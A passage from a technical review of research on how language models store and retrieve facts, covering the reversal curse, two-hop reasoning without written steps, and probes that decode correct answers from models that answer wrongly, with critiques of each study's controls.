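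Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that these models store the two directions as separate entries. They found that the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and that no simple shift led from one to the other. This is weaker evidence than the zero scores because they compared the states just before the answer, when the model is about to produce A in one case and B in the other. Those states should differ even if both draw on a single stored fact.

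*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts when regularising examples are added to its training data. These examples don't state the facts in reverse.

### The curse in current models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a fact "encoded" if the model could supply it in its original passage, which tests the model's output, not its hidden states. When GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions about encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine points to two.

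This gap is much smaller than the one for invented celebrities, but GPT-5 may have learned these facts in both directions, since web text states many facts in both orders. Unlike the invented facts, the wiki facts don't rule this out, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models generalise better from one direction to the other. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) finds that models still struggle to name a child from a parent, yet can recognise the relation when they start from the child. It produces better training answers by scoring each candidate child in the direction the model has learned.

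### Out of reach, or only one way

One description of these results is that the model has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it when given B. Another is that the model has learned only to produce B when given A, which does not amount to storing the general fact.

Calderon and colleagues favour the first. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. They argue that if the models can recognise the answer, they must have the association in both directions. But a model could also pass by recalling what it has learned about each person listed and comparing this with the question, which needs only the link from A to B.

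Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found good evidence that models do this. They fine-tuned six models on the invented celebrities. When names had come first in training, the models could almost never supply the name for a description (0.3 to 3.9 per cent), but they picked it from four options 65 to 78 per cent of the time. When descriptions had come first, the models supplied the name 85 to 94 per cent of the time, but picked it from four options only 22 to 31 per cent of the time, which is about chance. If multiple choice revealed a general fact, this second group should have found the multiple-choice questions easy. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, models usually began with a name from the list, and the second group had not learned to go from a name to a description.

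Better scores after reasoning are ambiguous for the same reason. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that reasoning brings out single facts that a model otherwise almost never produces. For a reverse question, though, the model may be listing likely names and checking each one forwards. A printed phone book contains the information needed to find a number's owner, but it is sorted by name, so you have to check the entries one by one.

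*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) clarifies what would count as reaching a stored fact. The researchers studied models that could complete "The capital of X is" but failed on "The capital of X:". Changing the hidden state just before the answer could make retrieval succeed or fail, and the effect carried over to other facts and even other relations, such as currencies. A change that works for many countries cannot itself contain each country's capital, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

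Nothing comparable has worked for reversal after ordinary next-word training on names. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a model on 39,800 sequences that stated nearly all of their facts in both directions, and it still could not reverse the 200 facts it had seen in only one direction. This result and the lack of any rise in the correct name's probability together favour the one-way description for facts that a model has read in a single order. The single biographies fit the first description better, since the model could recite the employer but not retrieve it from the name. Even there, the model had learned to produce the employer from one particular cue, the preceding text.

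Two experiments could separate the descriptions more clearly. In the first, researchers would use some facts to find a single change to the hidden state, then test whether that same change makes the model answer reverse questions about other facts immediately, without a list of options or written reasoning. If it did, that would show that a route from B to A was already there. In the second, they would edit a model so that "Uriah Hawthorne" no longer leads to "Abyssal Melodies", then repeat the multiple-choice test. If the model still picked Hawthorne for the title, its choice could not depend on the forward link alone.

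## Two-step questions: combining stored facts without writing out the steps

The small models trained on invented biographies could name a person's university subject, but could hardly use it in a further step unless they wrote it down first. Researchers study the same difficulty in large models with two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first fact is that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and the second is that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The question never names Lennon, who is called the bridging entity because he is the answer to the first part and the subject of the second.

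A model that is allowed to write a chain of thought can write Lennon's name and then look up his spouse. Most of the experiments below don't allow this, so the model has to identify Lennon and use that result within the computation that produces the answer. Unlike RoBERTa in the whale questions, the model is not given either fact in the text.

### The compositionality gap

A model can get a two-hop question wrong simply because it lacks one of the facts. To exclude such cases, Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) considered only the questions for which a model answers both parts correctly when asked separately. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of those questions that the model still gets wrong.

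| | Combined question right | Combined question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| At least one part wrong | 3 | 37 | 40 |

The gap is 36 / 60, or 60 per cent. This excludes the bottom row, where the model answered three combined questions correctly without being able to supply one of the facts. It probably guessed or had memorised those answers, so a correct answer may not mean that the model combined the facts.

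Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models and found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models, using 100 examples from each of four tasks. In one task, the model must give the birth year of a book's author, and in another, the capital of the country where a park is located. The gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 per cent in the largest (405 billion), but the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest.

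They also tested models that reason before answering. The gap was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, reasoning reduced the gap only from 41 to 31 per cent. These averages cover more than stored facts about the world, because the other two tasks were to translate a word's opposite into Spanish and to add 100 to a number and double the result.

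### Whether the model recalls the bridging entity and uses it

The gap shows that models fail to combine facts, but it doesn't show which step fails. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They gave three sizes of Llama 2 a set of 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

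For the first step, they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. They then checked whether "Stevie", the start of Stevie Wonder's name, was more probable than when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller". For the second step, they changed the hidden state very slightly in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable. If the model uses the bridging entity, its predictions should move towards those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

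The table shows how often each test succeeded in the layer where it succeeded most often.

| Model | Bridging entity recalled | Prediction moved the right way | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 64% | 46% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 72% | 65% | 43% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 61% | 45% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Recall improved with model size, but use did not. The last column is also less impressive than it looks. For the smallest model, the two tests succeeded at rates of 0.71 and 0.64. If they were independent, both would succeed at a rate of 0.45, which is almost exactly what was observed, so success in one apparently didn't make success in the other more likely. The second test also counts a shift of any size, as did the measure on which Llama 3.1 scored as highly sensitive to "not".

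The averages combine kinds of question with very different results. On questions about who leads the country with a certain national anthem, the 70-billion-parameter model recalled the country in up to 100 per cent of cases, and stronger recall moved its prediction in the right direction in up to 82 per cent of cases.

The evidence of use is more direct for a single question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

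The swap in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows that the later computation takes a state and returns its capital, which a fixed link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not do. It is weaker evidence that the model needed Texas to reach "Austin", because a model that used such a link might also switch to "Sacramento" if researchers activated "California" strongly enough.

Some correct answers seem to involve no bridging entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into words at each layer. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite appeared in English first. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even when the year was right. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be perfect).

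The director could have been present in a form that this method can't read, although a second decoding method gave similar results. The model may also have learned a direct link from films to years. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that intermediate answers were rarer in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input word's vector nearly produced the answer's vector (r² = 0.65).

### When the first step finishes too late

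A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so it can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers after the one where it identifies Lennon. Biran and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fail because they identify him too late.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and can look up spouses only in layers 8 to 14. If Lennon's identity reaches the last word of the prompt by layer 7, the model can still find Ono. If it arrives at layer 16, the layers that could have used it have already run. The researchers' remedy, back-patching, would work like this:

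1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at the last word after layer 16, when it encodes Lennon.
2. Run the same question again, but after layer 6 replace the hidden state at the last word with the saved one.
3. Let layers 7 to 32 run as usual. The state now enters layers 8 to 14 with Lennon already in it, and the model can look up Ono.

The saved state comes from the model's own run on the same question, so nobody has told the model about Lennon.

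In the experiment, the researchers did not know which layers to use, so they tried different pairs. They tested six models, each on questions it had missed although it could answer both parts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had missed 371 such questions. Back-patching at the last word produced the right answer to 47 per cent of them, and back-patching at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" produced it for 39 per cent. Across all six models, the rates ranged from 32 to 66 per cent.

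The test behind these rates was lenient, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Some repairs might be luck, and pasting in states from unrelated questions the same number of times would show how many. Still, the successful pairs followed a pattern. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, repairs at the last word mostly moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

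The evidence about timing is mixed. To find the layer at which a model had identified Lennon, the researchers pasted its hidden state into another prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model then named him. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the bridging entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in two of the six models the entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

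The researchers could often decode the bridging entity even when a model failed, in 41 to 78 per cent of failures depending on the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figure was 46 per cent for both right and wrong answers, so decoding the entity did not predict whether this model would answer correctly. The repairs are more informative because they show that the model's weights and its own hidden states were often enough to produce an answer that the normal run did not reach.

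### Ruling out memorised answers

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Many pages about "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, so a model could link the song to her without identifying Lennon as its performer.

Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer through the simplest shortcuts, which they detected by deleting parts of each question. For example, the complete question might be "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it was probably guessing a well-known name. If it gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it was probably relying on a link between the song and Ono. This left each model with about 70,000 to 74,000 of the original 82,020 questions. But the filter cannot detect questions for which a model has memorised the answer to the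 complete question.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by using invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on the names of 693 couples and the birthplace of one spouse in each. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these couples, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. The researchers then asked the two-hop question about the other 243 couples.

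The models recalled the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could measure the probability of the right city in two models, and in both it was no higher than that of a city taken from another question. The same was true of the right name in reversed questions about invented celebrities.

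Late timing does not easily explain this result. If models stored facts in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the higher layers on the second. Accuracy stayed at chance, though this training made the model worse at recalling each fact separately.

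Another experiment trained a middle layer to encode the bridging entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether encoding the entity would have helped.

The models did better in three other conditions:

- When both facts had appeared in the same training document, accuracy rose above chance. The model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing in this case.
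- When both facts were in the prompt, accuracy also rose above chance, without any fine-tuning. The model did not have to retrieve anything from its weights.
- When the first fact was invented but the second was real, accuracy was about 20 per cent. The researchers taught Llama 3 that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, then asked who created that language.

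The third condition is the best evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts, because no text could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. But the model answered only 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. It got more than 99 per cent of the first facts right and about 65 per cent of the second, so it could have reached about 65 per cent. The difference implies a compositionality gap of roughly 70 per cent.

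### A second fact that the model has only seen alone

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents Hay one way when it is about to output her name and another way when it reads her name and looks up her birthplace. Wang and Sun proposed much the same explanation for the reversal curse. If this explanation is right, writing the name down should help, because the name then enters the first layer as an ordinary word.

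Experiments with small models support a similar account. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts. The models saw every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples. Accuracy on new combinations depended on how the second fact had appeared in training. The models learned to answer if that fact had been the second step of another question, even when they had seen the first fact only on its own. Accuracy stayed near chance, however long training went on, if they had seen the second fact only on its own.

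The researchers attribute this to the lower and upper layers learning different tasks. When a model learns a fact such as "Lennon's spouse is Ono" in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have to find Lennon first, so the upper layers would have to look up his spouse, which they have never learned to do.

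To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the missing facts, using hidden states as inputs instead of words. Performance on the failing combinations improved substantially, although the extra training contained no two-hop questions. They got a similar improvement from a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, so the layers that can look up the first fact are available again for the second. Back-patching similarly gives an ordinary model another chance to look up the second fact.

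This would also explain why Llama 3 could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. Ordinary text refers to Scala in many indirect ways, so training has probably taught the model to use facts about it as a second step. The model has had no such training with Hay's birthplace. If the explanation is right, large models should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, even though this also combines one real fact with one invented fact. Researchers could test this.

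Looping may not be enough under normal training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that most controlled studies train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every word. They designed looped models that pass the bridging entity to the second loop as an ordinary word vector. When trained only on answers, two of the three versions were almost perfect on questions whose bridging entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. The models trained on every word improved at first and then got worse. Even then, these models could still recall both facts, and the decline came from the second step.

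When models do write out their steps, they seem to do most of the computation as they write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained linear probes to find the values of A and B. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probes found B in 50.5 per cent of cases and A in 17.9 per cent. While it wrote, these figures rose to 100 per cent for B and 97.4 per cent for A. Changing hidden states in the written steps could change the final answer, but changing those in the original problem could not. The prompts included worked examples with every step written out, so the results don't show what the model could do if it had to answer without writing out steps.

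### Current results without written reasoning

Increasing scale improves accuracy on two-step questions somewhat, but slowly. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, November 2026) reports birth-year tests on models trained from scratch on ordinary text. Every model scored at least 99.1 per cent on one-step questions, but most were close to guessing on what Allen-Zhu describes as arguably the simplest two-step version. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

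The largest commercial models do better, even on questions designed to exclude shortcuts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from real facts that rarely appear together in text. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions also have so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5 per cent.

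Greenblatt also tried adding filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The models had to answer immediately after the filler.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had stored nearly all the facts it needed, since it got 99.7 per cent of the single steps right, and it got 96.8 per cent of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning it did worse than Opus 4, so its compositionality gap on the two-step questions was at least about 69 per cent.

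The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked an answer wrong if the service returned any reasoning, but the model could have reasoned without the service showing it. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10 per cent. The results date from January 2026, and newer models may score higher, given the trend from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro.

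Models seem to be worse at using one retrieved fact to retrieve another than at handling several facts at once. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7 per cent of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, which it can retrieve independently. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 36.0 per cent. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two- or three-step questions, though it could do this by matching text in the tables.

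The effect of the filler also shows that a shortage of layers cannot explain every failure. The extra numbers give the model more positions at which to compute, but they do not lengthen the longest chain of layers between the question and the answer. Gemini 3 Pro therefore already had enough layers for the questions it answered only with filler. The filler may give it more chances to complete the first step early enough for the second.

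## Correct answers found inside models that answer wrongly

Biran and colleagues could often decode the bridging entity from a model that then gave the wrong final answer. Other researchers have looked for the final answer itself in such cases. If a probe finds it, the model may have had the answer and failed to give it, or the probe may have reached the answer another way, such as by using a regularity in the test questions or computing it from simpler information.

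### Choosing among a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark from the models' hidden states. The probes worked best on the answer's own tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for the instruction-tuned Mistral scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the best method based on output token probabilities.

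Much of this may have little to do with the particular answer. A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 76 per cent. It was probably detecting which questions were hard for the model, and a model can encode that it is likely to be wrong without encoding the correct answer.

Orgad and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of trivia questions. One of these groups contains questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. Picking the most common answer nearly always fails there by definition, so a large gain is easier to achieve than on questions in general. Where the model was mostly right, the probe hardly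 helped. (The paper also reports a large gain for a group in which the right answer never appeared, which is impossible and presumably a slip for the neighbouring group.)

The probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat the output probabilities, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. The probes had apparently not found a general signal for truth.

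### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the comparison of answers to one question into a definition. Take a question with a list of possible answers, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, measured by that score, is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

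The researchers tried three external scores, which were the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and the answer.

The table gives most of these scores for Gemma 2 9B on one question, which was what company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

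| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

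Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight, although it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. Both right answers share a word with the question, which may have helped the probe.

In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer from a database if it was not among them. The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. It was 40 per cent higher on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

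For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9 per cent of all questions, the probe still ranked the database's answer above every wrong one. In 7.2 per cent of all questions, the probe did this and the model gave the database's answer a probability below 1 per cent. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because the lists of wrong answers were long. Those for questions about spouses seem to have averaged more than 200 wrong answers, so a random ranking would put the right answer first less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

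Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the database's answer had always been among the options, but that requires having the right answer already.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

The definition compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't score well just by detecting which questions are hard. The definition still doesn't show what the probe recognises.

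Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. In each training pair, the right answer was the model's first choice and matched the database's wording exactly. The wrong answer was sampled at a setting that makes unusual outputs more likely. A probe trained on these pairs could learn in part to prefer answers that look like database entries, and the added answers are database entries. One could test this by including database answers that belong to other questions as wrong options, since they have the same form.

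The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, while the external scores involved no training. This difference may explain some of the 40 per cent.

Even if the probe detects correctness, it reads a hidden state that forms only after the model has been shown the answer. When the model writes "BMW", it has not formed that state for "Volvo Buses". The results are therefore evidence that the model can recognise answers it almost never produces. Similarly, models trained on invented celebrities could pick a name from a list but could not produce it without the list.

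Three studies from 2026 come closer to showing that a model had the answer when it failed, because their probes read hidden states from the prompt alone.

### A value lost in a long prompt

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign "apple" to KEY1 and later "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1's value. In a second task, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. The filler repeats a wrong value 12 times. The answer could be any of about 50 words, so guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

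They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but report probe results only for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. For each condition, they ran 800 prompts and used half to train a linear probe to identify the right word from the hidden state just before the answer. They then tested the probe on the prompts in the other half for which the model had named a wrong candidate.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model right | Probe, first layer | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer |
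|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9 per cent quoted in the paper's summary is the highest of the four scores and is based on about 205 prompts. All four are well above chance, and the near-chance scores in the first layer show that the last token itself doesn't reveal the answer. The model must have brought information about the right word forward from earlier in the prompt.

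That information may not have included which key the word belonged to. In the first task, the question is always about KEY1, and the filler repeats only KEY2's word. If the hidden state recorded just the two words and how often each occurred, a trained probe could still answer correctly by learning to pick the rarer one. The probe would then be doing the step that the model failed to do. Asking about KEY2 in half the prompts, with the same filler, would remove this shortcut.

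Karim and colleagues ran pairs of prompts to locate the failure. The prompts in each pair had the same keys and words but different filler, and the model answered only one correctly. They pasted activity from the successful run into the failing one and measured how much this restored of the correct word's lost lead over its competitor. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, pasting in the attention output of layer 33 restored 18 per cent. The output of the last layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, widened the deficit by 20 per cent.

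They conclude that late attention restores the right value and late MLPs corrupt it. The claim about the MLPs doesn't follow. If the last MLP had caused the error, replacing its output with its output from a successful run should have helped. The replacement made the result worse, so the MLP's output had favoured the right word more in the failing run than in the successful one.

The researchers also repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With these reminders, Qwen went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400 in the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens. This shows that the model can copy a nearby value, but not that it had retained the distant one. The researchers describe controls with irrelevant or false reminders, but report results only for true ones.

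### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the base models were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

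The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to predict how many times the letter occurs in a word. They used up to 1,000 words for each count, including zero, and tested the probe on other words. Accuracy was above 80 per cent in most layers at the word's last token. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was consistently below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information appears to be lost between the word and the answer.

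Datta and colleagues say that the count is just as decodable when the model answers wrongly, but they don't give separate figures for those cases. A rough calculation supports them. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 33 per cent, the probe must be right and the model wrong in at least 47 per cent of cases, which is 70 per cent of the model's errors. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of words. The probe's average is also hard to interpret, because the count of a rare letter is nearly always zero or one, and guessing between the two would score 50 per cent.

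They argue that control tasks are unnecessary because no test word appears in the training data and a linear probe has little capacity to memorise. Keeping the words separate is a good safeguard, though related forms such as "apple" and "apples" could still be split between the training and test sets.

Neither precaution prevents the probe from counting the letters itself. Suppose the hidden state for "apple" has one number that is 1 if the second letter is "p" and another that is 1 if the third letter is "p". A linear probe can add them and get 2, even if the model never adds them. These results are good evidence that the models encode spelling, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that they compute the count. If a model computes the count, its representation of "2" should be similar for every letter, so a probe trained on counts of "p" should also work for "s", at least at the end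 of the prompt.

To find where in the model the wrong answer becomes favored, the researchers converted hidden states at successive layers into word probabilities. In about 100 cases where the model was wrong, they measured the gap between its eventual answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-last layer's MLP widened the gap by about 4 points, the last layer's attention by 9, and its MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the gap.

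Datta and colleagues call this active suppression of the right answer, but a simple bias would look the same. If late components always push Qwen towards "1", they will seem to suppress the right answer when it is 2 or 3 and to support it when it is 1. Measuring only wrong answers leaves out the cases where the right answer is 1.

They also pasted activity between prompts with different words or letters. No single attention head carried the count to the end of the prompt. Pasting in one head's activity from the original prompt lowered the model's preference for the right count by 10 to 15 per cent. They place this head in the final layer, number 32, but Karim and colleagues report results up to layer 35 for the same model family.

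### Stories that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest gap. It used 80 yes-or-no questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across Mistral 7B, a DeepSeek model and seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a linear probe was right at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models answered correctly 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

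The two figures may not measure the same ability. Ding and Zhang trained the probe on stories that agree with common sense, using 80 questions about whether one thing causes another and 80 with cause and effect reversed. They report that it scored 99.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on the unusual stories. That matches 159 right answers out of 160, but is impossible with 80 questions, where 79 right answers would be 98.8 per cent. The probe therefore seems to have been tested on both kinds of question and to have judged which kind each one was, while the model had to answer yes or no. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is "partly confounded with question format". A probe on Qwen2.5-7B already reached 98.8 per cent on the ordinary stories at layer 4 of 28, which also suggests that it relied on a fairly simple feature of the wording.

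Common sense doesn't explain the wrong answers well either. If models had ignored the stories and relied on common sense, they should have scored close to zero on the unusual stories and high on the ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.0 per cent on the unusual stories and 53.7 per cent on the ordinary ones. Three of the nine models answered "yes" at least 95 per cent of the time, which gives a score near 50 per cent regardless of the story.

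Ding and Zhang included several controls. Probes trained on random labels scored only 64 to 69 per cent. But a question and its reversal always got the same random label, so this control cannot detect a probe that relies on the difference between them. Probes on layers chosen in advance scored at least 91.9 per cent, so picking the best layer made little difference.

A stricter test comes closer to ruling that out. It used six kinds of question, including some about things that share a cause and some about things that merely occur together. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model itself were both right every time, so there was no gap to explain. When the researchers left two matched kinds of question out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3 per cent, while the model still answered all of them correctly. In that case, the model used information that the probe did not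 detect.

They made three changes inside Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Removing a direction.** They found the main direction separating questions from their reversals and removed it from layer 27. The difference between the model's outputs for the two versions fell by 96 per cent, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. But erasing the probe's label with LEACE reduced the difference by only 22 per cent, so most of the difference did not depend on what a linear probe could read.
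- **Changing its strength.** Moving the hidden state along that direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.
- **Replacing the whole state.** They took 42 questions the model had got wrong and pasted in a state from an ordinary story it had judged correctly. The model then got 24 right, compared with 13 when the state came from a random question.

The last result provides little information about the original states. Layer 27 is the model's final layer, so the pasted state determines the answer, and the model gives the answer to the other question.

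The model's own output is better evidence that it could use the direction of cause and effect. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two arrows, labelled A and B, it was right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.3 per cent when they asked a plain yes-or-no question. The right arrow seems always to have been A, so a preference for "A" may have raised the score. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed below 40 per cent when the researchers relabelled "yes" as A and "no" as B.

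### Which controls answer which objections

All these studies infer from a probe's success that the model itself had the answer. The inference can fail in several ways, and each needs its own control.

| Possible explanation | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised its training examples | Test it on new words or questions, or train it on random labels |
| The probe detects hard questions | Compare several answers to the same question |
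| The probe works out the answer from simpler information | Test it where the simpler information differs but the answer is the same |
| A regularity in the dataset gives the answer away | Change the questions so that the regularity no longer predicts the answer |
| The probe learned from labels that the model never had | Give the same labels to a method that sees only the model's outputs |

The studies address memorisation better than they address the other explanations. Gekhman and colleagues also rule out question difficulty. Ding and Zhang address regularities by using six kinds of question, but the gap disappeared when the confound was removed. The letter-counting probes are the most vulnerable to the third explanation, and the two-key probe is the most vulnerable to the fourth.

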